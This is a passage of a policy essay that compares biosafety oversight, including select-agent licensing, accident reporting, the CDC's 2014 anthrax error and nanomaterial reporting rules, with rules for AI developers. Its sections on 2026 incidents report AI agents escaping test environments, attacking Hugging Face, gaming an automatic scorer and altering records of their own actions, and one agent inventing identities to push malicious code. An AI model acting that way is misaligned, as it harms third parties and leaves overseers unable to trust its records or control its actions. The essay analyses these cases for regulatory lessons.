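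Requests fell steeply. Smith and colleagues think scientists have learned which experiments need approval and stopped asking about the others. Some may also have dropped ideas they expected the programme to refuse, or moved to other microbes. In 2024 only two requests met the definition, and the programme approved both.

### What the figures can show

By 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program had suspended or revoked ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this a reasonably high proportion of the roughly 300 registered institutions (GAO counted 276 in that period), which they think suggests that laboratories would take more risks without the programme. But the ten cases built up over 14 years, during which many institutions joined and left, so the proportion isn't a failure rate. The programme recorded two more suspensions in 2021, and no suspensions or revocations in 2024.

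A zero could mean that laboratories follow the rules, or that inspectors have become more lenient or have missed problems. The programme's counts have been incomplete before. It knew of ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen they meant to make harmless, and GAO (2016) found 11 more.

The programme also reports that since 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. This is a good record, but it depends partly on which agents the rules cover. It does not include the 2009 death of a University of Chicago scientist who caught a weakened strain of plague in his laboratory, because the rules exclude that strain.

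These figures cannot show how many attacks the programme has prevented, because attacks with these agents were very rare before 2002 as well, and a would-be thief who gave up leaves no record. The best argument for the programme is that Harris could buy plague bacteria through the post, whereas a supplier who sold them to someone like him now would be committing a crime. The three former CDC officials whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed all thought registration worked, but they had all been inspectors in the programme and might be expected to think so.

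The burden the rules place on research is no easier to measure. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security. By 2016, laboratories had destroyed microbe collections in 13 documented cases because of confusion over what the list covered. But the evidence on whether the rules have held back research as a whole is contradictory.

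### Canada's licence

A list can leave out familiar microbes as well as new ones. The tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent, so neither the select-agent rules nor the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research would stop a private company from making a drug-resistant strain with its own money.

Canada bases its licensing on activities, so a laboratory needs a licence to produce, store, import or otherwise handle human pathogens and toxins, with some exceptions for low-risk ones. Canada also keeps lists of specific agents. The strictest list bans all work with smallpox, and another covers "security sensitive" agents, which need extra protection. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a finding that these agents account for only 0.2 per cent of the laboratory work that Canada regulates.

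A research organisation must submit its dual-use plan to get the licence, and its scientists must then tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer about any work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. If our imaginary company were in Canada, it would have to assess the resistant strain before making it, even if the strain wasn't on a list.

The Canadian system can cover a microbe that does not exist yet, but only if someone in the laboratory recognises the danger. The government's more detailed advice, to review every project for dual-use potential from planning to publication, is optional. Few figures exist on how well the system works. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think it handles new and uncertain risks better than the American one. Their evidence is mostly an article in *Science* that praised parts of the system and the impression of an interviewee who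 had never worked in Canada.

Britain requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen. The requirement also covers new microbes, but it may not cover a pathogen that a scientist makes more dangerous without genetic engineering.

### Checklists and judgement

American inspectors work largely from checklists, which contain the same requirements for every laboratory that handles agents in the same tier, so a laboratory knows what it has to do and two inspectors should reach the same conclusion. Checklists also help experts with complicated jobs, such as surgeons, who lose fewer patients when they use one.

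A laboratory can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be dangerous in a way that the people who wrote the list did not foresee. Under a risk-based approach, inspectors look at each laboratory and decide what it needs, which takes better inspectors. GAO found that most inspectors in the American programme had relevant advanced degrees, but that their skills and methods varied a good deal. One of the former officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some arrived straight from university and started work after five days' training.

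Several official reviews have urged the programme to rely more on judgement, and it commissioned a study of the options from Sandia National Laboratories, but little has changed. One interviewee thought that officials were afraid of being blamed for an accident. Under a checklist, the CDC can say that the laboratory should have followed it, but if an inspector had judged the laboratory safe, the mistake would be the CDC's.

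The most ambitious idea was to replace the list with predictions of how dangerous a microbe is, based on its genetic sequence. In 2010 the US National Research Council concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were decades away. Given recent AI models, this forecast may prove too pessimistic, though a regulator would need far more reliable answers than they give. The council also warned that a tool for making these predictions would help people design dangerous microbes. It suggested a more modest step, a database of worrying sequences that would prompt a closer look without automatically triggering the law.

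### Lessons for an AI licence

The idea of licensing AI developers was already popular when *Catching bugs* came out in December 2023. That May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with an independent licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require companies to join a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced model, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

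Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw three main lessons from the select-agent rules. The first is that a government can license development as well as sale. Most licences apply when a company wants to sell something, but a laboratory needs one just to keep plague bacteria in a freezer, because an accident or theft can happen there. AI models can also do harm before release, since someone can steal the weights or the model can misbehave during training. They would license only the riskiest models, much as the select-agent rules don't cover most of microbiology.

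The government can also employ its own inspectors instead of leaving technical work to outside auditors, although outsiders could usefully advise the inspectors and check their findings. Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubt that hiring inspectors would be as easy in AI, because an AI researcher might give up most of her income to join the government, whereas a microbiologist who joins the CDC may take a modest pay cut.

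They also conclude that a list of known dangers is a poor defence against new ones, so AI rules need room for judgement. But they don't think judgement is enough, because experts may be unable to predict what a model will do. They would combine it with checklists, more safety research and, if nobody can show that the risk is acceptable, a slower pace or a pause. They suggest keeping some tests secret so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Secrecy makes sense for test questions but not for the rules, which companies have to know in order to follow.

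Anderson-Samways and Acharya say in an editorial note that some of their lessons are proposals that AI experts already had good reason to favour, such as licensing. The programme offers a model for such a licence, but it isn't the reason for wanting one. Other lessons are general points about regulation that they came across during the research, such as the advantages of checklists. The programme gives better support for the lesson about the weakness of lists, because its rules miss most engineered pathogens.

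Licensing is harder to apply to AI models than to pathogens. An official can tell a company whether it needs a licence for plague bacteria by checking a list. For an AI model, the official would have to set a threshold for either capability or computing power. A developer may not know that its model has crossed a capability threshold until after training. A computing threshold would catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones that developers had trained more efficiently.

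Revoking a licence would also achieve less in AI than in biosafety. Inspectors can make a laboratory destroy or transfer its plague bacteria and then check the freezer, but they could never be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model's weights.

### What AI law now provides

The European Union does not license AI models, but it has given its executive, the European Commission, some of an inspector's powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

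These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

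For a large company, such a fine would be far bigger than any under the select-agent law. But a laboratory has to wait for an inspection before it can receive a select agent, while an AI developer can train and release a model without anyone's approval. The Commission may also have little say over models that a company keeps for its own use, because the duties mainly apply to models put on the European market.

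Illinois has chosen audits. An auditor can find out whether a company did what it promised, but someone else usually has to decide what happens if it didn't. Who picks and pays the auditor also matters, though independence from the company isn't enough. The outside firm that advised on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case worked for the Ministry of Defence, not the manufacturer, and still did not prevent the errors.

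The AI companies have promised to let outsiders in, and according to Amodei, embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In one respect this is better than a select-agent inspection. An inspector may spend a few days a year in a laboratory, but an evaluator with an employee's access can watch people make decisions, and it is hard for a company to hide problems from someone who is always there.

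Outside access has exposed a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the company's later repairs. A registered laboratory, by contrast, must send the programme documentary proof that it has fixed the problems inspectors found, and it can lose its registration if it doesn't.

Unless a contract or a law says otherwise, the company decides what an embedded evaluator may see and publish, and can end the arrangement. A law would partly remedy this if it required companies to give evaluators access and required evaluators to report serious problems to a regulator, who could then act.

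### Screening customers

Biologists can order DNA by post, and the companies that make it have to decide whom to supply. The select-agent rules cover genetic material that could by itself produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not most shorter pieces, so much of the screening of orders is voluntary. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

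A supplier that doesn't screen its orders can charge less and deliver sooner. In 2024 the White House tried to change this by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did screen. The policy relied on the government's power as a customer, so it didn't affect private buyers. The executive order of May 2025 that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the screening rules.

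Voluntary screening of DNA orders can fail badly. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Screening that stops only two of 38 orders is a weak barrier, although some suppliers may have thought the customer was legitimate, and turning the fragments into a virus would take much more work.

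AI companies have begun to vet customers in a similar way, as OpenAI did when it limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In biology, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard allowed the company to give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls compensated. Vaccine researchers and security engineers often need to ask questions that a model with strict safeguards refuses, so safeguards without exceptions would hinder people working on defences.

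An AI company has a harder job than a DNA supplier in deciding what to refuse. The supplier can check an order against a database of dangerous sequences, but a nurse and someone planning an attack might ask an AI model the same question about how a virus spreads. The AI company has more control after the sale, because it can monitor how a customer uses the model and close the account, while a supplier can't take back DNA it has shipped.

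In both businesses, a customer who passes vetting may still intend harm, or someone else may be using the account. A university address shows only where a person works. GovAI's proposed biosafety certificate would show an AI company that a customer had been trained to handle pathogens, which gives some reassurance about accidents but little about motive. An FBI check like the one for select agents would help somewhat, but a private company can't order one for its customers.

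Customers can also bypass suppliers' checks. A laboratory can buy a benchtop machine and make its own DNA without a supplier seeing each order, unless the manufacturer has built screening into the machine. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open AI model and run it privately. The machine's manufacturer can vet the buyer and later refuse to supply the chemicals, but a developer that has published its model's weights has no further contact with the people who use them.

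## Reporting and investigating accidents

Even licensed laboratories have accidents, and regulators usually find out only if someone at the laboratory reports them. Reporting rules have to specify which accidents count and how soon to report them. They also have to get people to report when they are embarrassed or afraid of losing their funding, and even then accidents that nobody notices will go unreported.

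### What a laboratory has to report

If the biologist who studies dengue virus pricks her finger on a contaminated needle, her university has to tell the NIH. Under the NIH Guidelines, the university must immediately report any accident at BSL-2 that clearly exposes someone to an engineered microbe. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, it must also immediately report possible exposures. It has 30 days to report other significant accidents, illnesses and breaches of the Guidelines.

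Mississippi State University interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours and requires researchers to notify its biosafety officer and biosafety committee as well as the NIH. According to Northern Kentucky University, researchers generally don't have to report a minor spill of a low-risk microbe if they cleaned it up properly and it didn't breach containment.

Under the select-agent rules, the company that wants to test a plague vaccine would have to report any theft, loss or release of its bacteria. A loss means the laboratory can't account for some of its stock, and it must report this even if the missing vial turns up later. A release means the agent has got past the main safety barriers or a worker has been exposed. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the company to notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately and send a completed form within seven days.

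Neither set of rules waits for anyone to fall ill.

### Reading the counts

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks, monitoring or preventive treatment after releases, and none of them became ill.

Laboratories that are not registered to hold select agents sent in 190 of the 273 reports, and 876 of the 945 people worked in these laboratories. A hospital laboratory, for example, might test a feverish patient's blood on an open bench and learn only afterwards that it contained a listed bacterium. Without the duty to report, the programme would know little about most of these exposures.

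HHS and USDA's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) gives a total of 83 reports from February 2003 to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The 282 reports in 2024 were about 13 times that annual rate. Hospitals do not explain the whole increase, because registered laboratories alone reported 83 releases in 2024, as many as all the thefts, losses and releases reported in the earlier period of nearly four years.

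More registered laboratories probably recognise a reportable accident and know what to do about it. They are unlikely to have become so much more careless, especially as their number has generally fallen since 2015. The 2024 figures give some support to the idea that reporting has improved. About half of the registered laboratories' reports involved little or no risk of exposure, as one would expect if people were reporting doubtful cases. Most of the nine losses resulted from poor record-keeping, such as vials that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory.

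A high count of reported accidents can reflect better reporting or more accidents. Telling which would require an independent measure, such as regular blood tests to find workers who had been infected without knowing it, and many high-containment laboratories don't do these tests routinely. A regulator that treated a high count as a sign of a bad laboratory would soon receive fewer reports.

The absence of illness is also weaker evidence than it looks. If something has not happened in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. For 945 people, this is roughly 0.3 per cent. Some of them also received antibiotics or other preventive treatment, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens to people whose exposures nobody reports.

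### Anthrax at the CDC, 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was studying whether a new machine could identify anthrax bacteria faster. On 5 June a scientist working at BSL-3 treated samples of eight dangerous bacteria to kill them, so that other laboratories could handle them at BSL-2. The scientist followed a procedure that colleagues used on *Brucella*, which doesn't form spores. Anthrax bacteria do, and the spores are much harder to kill.

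The scientist put some of the treated material on plates to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the samples out of BSL-3 and, between 6 and 12 June, took some to two other laboratories.

The CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had planned to sterilise and throw away the plates after the first day, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. The CDC (2014) admits in its report that nobody would have discovered the accident if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

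The laboratory immediately reported the accident to the CDC's responsible official and to the regulators of select agents. The CDC told the public on 19 June. CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported that the agency was monitoring about 75 staff and giving them antibiotics. None of them is known to have developed anthrax. The CDC later tested the treatment meant to kill the bacteria on 50,000 spores, and four survived. It concluded that staff were very unlikely to have come into contact with live bacteria.

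The response to the accident was weaker than the report on it. Nobody was clearly in charge for the first week. Some scientists learned of the accident only when they saw people closing and decontaminating laboratories near their own. Investigators could not fully rely on door records to work out who had been in the rooms, because staff had followed one another in without swiping their cards.

The CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. It also found that the supervisor had asked for disease-causing strains when harmless ones would have worked. Neither the supervisor nor the scientist knew of published research reporting that a similar treatment did not reliably sterilise anthrax samples.

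The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out vials of anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It introduced new checks afterwards, but wrote them for DNA samples. The 2014 samples contained protein, so the scientist didn't apply the checks. Investigations often lead to narrow fixes like this, which do little more than prevent the same accident from happening again.

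The CDC, which also helps enforce the select-agent rules, investigated itself and published its findings four weeks after the discovery. The Department of Agriculture investigated separately, and the laboratory could not resume work with select agents until it had dealt with both sets of findings.

The CDC also stopped biological material from leaving any of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories while it reviewed their procedures. It created a single post responsible for laboratory safety and promised to appoint outside advisers. Its regulators said they would press other institutions to prove that their methods for killing pathogens worked.

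As the CDC was finishing its report, its leaders learned that one of its influenza laboratories had accidentally mixed H5N1 into a milder virus and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory earlier that year. The CDC later said the accident was reported late partly because staff had not properly understood the reporting rules. In September, a review of more than eight million stored samples found forgotten vials of select agents, including eight of the bacterium that causes botulism, according to the CDC. The summer's reforms did not prevent another accident of the same general kind in December. The CDC reports that someone moved Ebola virus that might still have been live from a BSL-4 laboratory to a BSL-2 one, where a technician worked on it.

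### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

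Once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach, it told the public faster than the CDC had in 2014. Its main failure was in noticing the problem too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

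OpenAI investigated the attack with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including records of the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

The outside investigators changed the explanation of the incident. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as legitimately found, and some altered records of their own actions. A company that believed the first explanation might only hide the solutions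 better, which would do little to stop agents from falsifying records.

But OpenAI chose these investigators and limited their review to 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the AI agents. In 2014 the Department of Agriculture could investigate the CDC's laboratory as a regulator and back the order keeping it closed to work with select agents, powers that METR and Redwood Research did not have over OpenAI.

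### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

At least three months therefore passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. Such a delay can include both the time a company takes to notice a breach and the time it then takes to disclose it, and a reporting deadline normally shortens only the second.

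In August the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed problems in its own tests. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that agents exceeded their instructions and acted on the open internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. This near miss is still worth knowing about. The institute also disclosed the total number of runs, so outsiders can calculate that about 8 per cent went wrong. They could not tell how common breaches were if a company disclosed three of them without saying how many tests it ran.

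OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government portal. The incident was public by 20 October 2026, when the virologist Angela Rasmussen alluded to it in her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*.

### What the AI laws require

Three sets of rules on reporting AI incidents are in force or about to be.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
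| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from tampered or stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Incidents that cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |

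The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It sets more exact reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face appears to have fallen far short of this threshold, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the provision on deception. That provision applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not apply if the developer was running a test designed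 to provoke such deception.

A regulator could argue that the agents met this definition when they altered records to fool the scorer, since the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that a test's scorer is not a safety control, or that the agents' behaviour did not make a catastrophe much more likely. If the provision did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report to the state. It made a public statement on 21 July, before the deadline, but the detailed findings about the scorer came out only in late August. A company may not recognise that an incident is reportable until someone has investigated it properly.

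New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, and if the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report it. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have fitted the attack better, because it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

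The European code is the most likely of these rules to cover the attack, because it mentions cyberattacks. Its five-day reporting deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have been 25 July. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and one of the two models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. But OpenAI did release the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is a reasonable case that the duty to report applied.

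Anthropic's breaches probably fall outside the California law, because a badly configured test that lets a model reach real systems isn't deception by the model, and nobody is known to have suffered physical harm. The RAISE Act would probably have excluded them for the same reasons. The European code would have required Anthropic to report any serious breach within five days of learning about it. At least one seems to have been serious, since malicious software ran on 15 systems.

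Whether the Australian portal case counts under these rules depends on what the agents did once they had access. Reading a few pages would probably not count under any of them. Disrupting an important public service might count in Europe, and deceiving OpenAI about it might count in California.

These AI laws mostly require a report only after serious harm, whereas a laboratory must report a release of plague bacteria even if everyone stays healthy. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 release reports in 2024, and would have received none if it had required harm on California's scale. A closer equivalent for AI would require a developer to report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if it did no damage.

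Such a rule could produce too many reports of trivial events, so it would need an exemption like the one for minor laboratory spills. GovAI's proposed registry for accidents and near misses involving both AI and biology would start with a shared classification of incidents, which seems a sensible way to decide which ones are minor.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in the summer of 2026, would instead put the duty to report on many of the organisations that AI agents might attack. According to IBTimes UK, data centres, technology suppliers and other critical suppliers would have 24 hours to make a first report of an incident. Reports from these organisations could help, since Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

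But if a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring may never trigger it. The CDC would have had nothing to report in 2014 if the steriliser door had opened. In biology, inventories and inspections partly make up for this because they can uncover problems that the laboratory missed.

### The "AI lab leak"

According to IBTimes UK, security researchers have begun to call an agent's escape from a test environment an "AI lab leak". Rasmussen extends the comparison by retelling the AI incidents of 2026 as a series of virus leaks and imagining how the public would react. In her story, two more laboratories eventually announce leaks, the first two admit to thousands of leaks, and Congress does nothing.

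She argues that virologists already answer to their institutions, to local and federal authorities and sometimes to international ones, while the AI companies that warn about dangerous biology largely regulate themselves. The reporting rules support her point. A university has to tell the NIH immediately if someone's finger is pricked with an engineered virus, but it is debatable whether OpenAI had to tell any American regulator that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company.

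She goes too far when she writes that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Critics of the H5N1 ferret experiments think that government-funded researchers took such a risk. A private American laboratory can also escape much of the oversight she describes if it avoids select agents.

The American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* describes a commentary by David Franz and James Le Duc, two former heads of high-containment laboratories. They argue for less government control, with responsibility for safety left to the leaders of research organisations. An AI executive could make much the same argument for leaving safety to the leaders of AI companies.

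Regulation in biology gives a worried technician somewhere to send a report and gives someone the power to act on it, but under-reporting is still common around the world. GAO found that even the American select-agent programme missed about half of the known cases in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen. American laboratories working with select agents reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010, but workers have caught infections in high-containment laboratories elsewhere, including in Singapore, Taiwan and Britain.

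The comparison also fits some AI incidents better than others. An escaped virus can spread without further help from the laboratory. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its models' weights left its computers in July, so the company could still shut the agents down. It later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. If a model copied its weights to computers outside the company's control, it would be much more like an escaped virus, because the developer could no longer switch it off.

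AI incidents can also leave better evidence than biological ones. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began, whereas Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and METR could read what the agents had written while deciding what to do. Investigators will have this advantage only if developers keep and share such records, and agents can't alter them first.

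## Defining nanomaterials and requiring companies to report them

With nanomaterials, regulators mostly asked companies to report products that nobody had shown to be harmful, so that officials would know where to look if evidence of harm appeared. Accident reports, by contrast, cover things that have already gone wrong. Before regulators could ask for reports on nanomaterials, they had to decide what counted as one.

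### The same substance at a smaller size

Chemical laws generally identify a substance by its molecular structure, so titanium dioxide counts as the same substance whether it is a lump or a powder. A company allowed to sell it does not usually need new permission to grind it more finely.

But size can change how a substance behaves. A cube one centimetre across has a surface of six square centimetres. The same material cut into cubes 10 nanometres across has 600 square metres of surface, and many chemical reactions happen at surfaces. Gold is normally unreactive, for example, but gold particles a few nanometres wide can speed up reactions.

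Very small particles can also cross barriers in the body that stop larger ones. France's health and safety agency, Anses, notes in *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) that nanomaterials are generally at least as toxic as the same substance in a coarser form. European officials now presume that inhaling long, multi-walled carbon nanotubes can cause cancer, but they have not classified graphite, the carbon in pencils, this way. So a safety test on the bulk form of a substance may provide little information about the nanoscale form.

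In 2007 a coalition of campaign groups called for a separate law on nanomaterials. Regulators instead added reporting and labelling rules to existing laws, as Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012) describe in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*. One reason was that nanotechnology covers so many different materials that an agency trying to regulate all of them would have struggled to prove that nanotechnology as such was dangerous.

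### Nanoscale chemicals in American law

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand, and the agency can restrict the chemical or ask for tests. If the chemical is already on the agency's inventory, the company can usually start making it without this notice.

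In 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale form was not new if the inventory already listed a substance with the same molecular identity. Nanoscale titanium dioxide was therefore an existing chemical. Carbon nanotubes generally counted as new, because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond.

A company that notifies the EPA of a new kind of nanotube typically enters a legal agreement with the agency. The company might have to give workers respirators, keep the nanotubes out of rivers and sell them only for certain uses, such as strengthening plastics. The agreement binds only that company, so the EPA often follows it with a "significant new use rule", which requires anyone else to notify the agency before using the nanotubes outside the same limits. Abbott and colleagues cite one such rule from May 2011 for multi-walled carbon nanotubes.

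Makers of nanoscale silver or titanium dioxide had no such duty. The EPA first asked companies to volunteer information, but it estimated that the submissions covered only about 10 per cent of the nanomaterials that might be on sale (EPA, 2017). In January 2017 it therefore issued a rule requiring companies to report, which Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) calls the first federal environmental regulation with reporting duties specifically for nanoscale materials.

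Companies that had made, imported or processed an existing chemical as a nanomaterial in the previous three years had until August 2018 to report it. They had to describe its identity, volume, manufacture and uses, and how people might come into contact with it. They also had to provide any safety data they already had, but did not have to do new tests. The rule had no minimum volume, whereas ordinary US chemical reporting applies only above 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes). EPA's *Fact Sheet* stresses that the agency had not concluded that nanomaterials were harmful and would use the reports to decide whether to take further action.

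Companies had trouble working out what to report. If a company made the same chemical in several "discrete forms", it had to report each one, and the definition of a discrete form depended on a complicated set of factors. *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017), a joint letter, asked the EPA to keep the rule on hold until six months after it issued guidance. The EPA had already postponed the start from May to August 2017, and published the final guidance on the day the rule took effect. Even then, the law firm commentary *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* described it as "still not straightforward" to tell whether a company had to report at all.

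The rule still applies to companies that plan to make a new discrete form. But each form needs only one report, so the EPA's records describe different forms at different times. A company that reported making ten kilograms of a form in 2018 would not normally have to report under this rule that it now makes ten tonnes.

### European rules on chemicals and cosmetics

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Since 2020 they have also had to provide specific information on each substance's "nanoforms". This fixes part of the problem American regulators had with existing chemicals, because registering the bulk form no longer automatically covers the nanoscale form.

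However, it misses smaller quantities, and Anses's *Nanomaterials* (2020) points out that small-quantity uses are very common. Companies also often register a substance as a group, which makes it harder to tell who is handling it.

Cosmetics law defines a nanomaterial as an intentionally made material that is insoluble or persists in the body, with an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nanometres. Manufacturers must put the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name on the label. Some nanomaterials, including those used as colourings, also need specific authorisation.

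French inspectors found that only one of the 13 sunscreens they tested in 2021 complied, according to the economy ministry's reply to Olive (2023), *Mieux contrôler et encadrer l'usage des nanoparticules*. Eleven contained titanium dioxide particles smaller than the law allows, and one had unlabelled nanoscale filters. Of 11 other cosmetics, five complied. The ministry ordered companies to correct their products, but had to ask authorities in other EU countries to follow up with the companies based there.

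The inspectors also tested four textile products for silver nanoparticles. Two contained silver that the sellers had not disclosed, and another lacked the silver nanoparticles its seller had advertised.

In 2024 inspectors concentrated on carbon black, the only nanoscale pigment authorised in European cosmetics. CosmeticOBS's *DGCCRF inspections for 2024–2025* (2026) reports that they visited 31 businesses and found irregularities at 23 per cent of them, which led to six orders to comply and one warning. These figures do not show that compliance has improved, because the inspectors looked at a different ingredient than before and counted businesses instead of products. Neither survey was a random sample of the market. But the sunscreen results suggest that a label is poor evidence of a product's contents unless someone tests the product.

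### Counting particles

Powders contain particles of many sizes, so a legal definition has to specify what share of them must be small. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, were between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions.

Suppose a sample contains 60 particles 50 nanometres across and 40 particles 500 nanometres across, all of them spheres of equal density. It qualifies, because 60 per cent of the particles are small. But a sphere's mass increases with the cube of its diameter, so each large particle weighs as much as 1,000 small ones. The small particles' share of the mass is:

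60 × 50³ ÷ (60 × 50³ + 40 × 500³) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

A sample of 49 spheres with a diameter of 90 nanometres and 51 with a diameter of 110 nanometres does not qualify as a nanomaterial, although the particles under 100 nanometres make up about 34 per cent of its mass.

Counting particles can reveal nanoscale dust that weighing would barely detect, because a small mass of it can contain an enormous number of particles. But the EPA's 2017 rule uses mass, exempting a substance if less than 1 per cent of its particles by weight are in the nanoscale range. The first sample would therefore be a nanomaterial in Europe but exempt from reporting in the United States.

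The 50 per cent cut-off is also disputed. EU cosmetics and food laws have set no minimum proportion, while EU chemicals laws use 50 per cent. The Commission wants 50 per cent everywhere. According to the ministry's reply to Olive, France has argued for a lower figure or none, because Anses found no scientific basis for 50 per cent.

The food colouring E171 illustrates France's concern. It consists of titanium dioxide, and European food safety experts estimated that nanoparticles made up no more than half of its particles by number, so a strict 50 per cent rule could have treated it as an ordinary material. In 2021 the experts said they could not rule out that E171 damaged DNA, and the EU withdrew its authorisation in 2022.

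The Commission revised its recommendation in June 2022. It kept the 50 per cent cut-off but removed the option to lower it to as little as 1 per cent for health, safety or environmental reasons. It also restricted the definition to solid particles and excluded single molecules.

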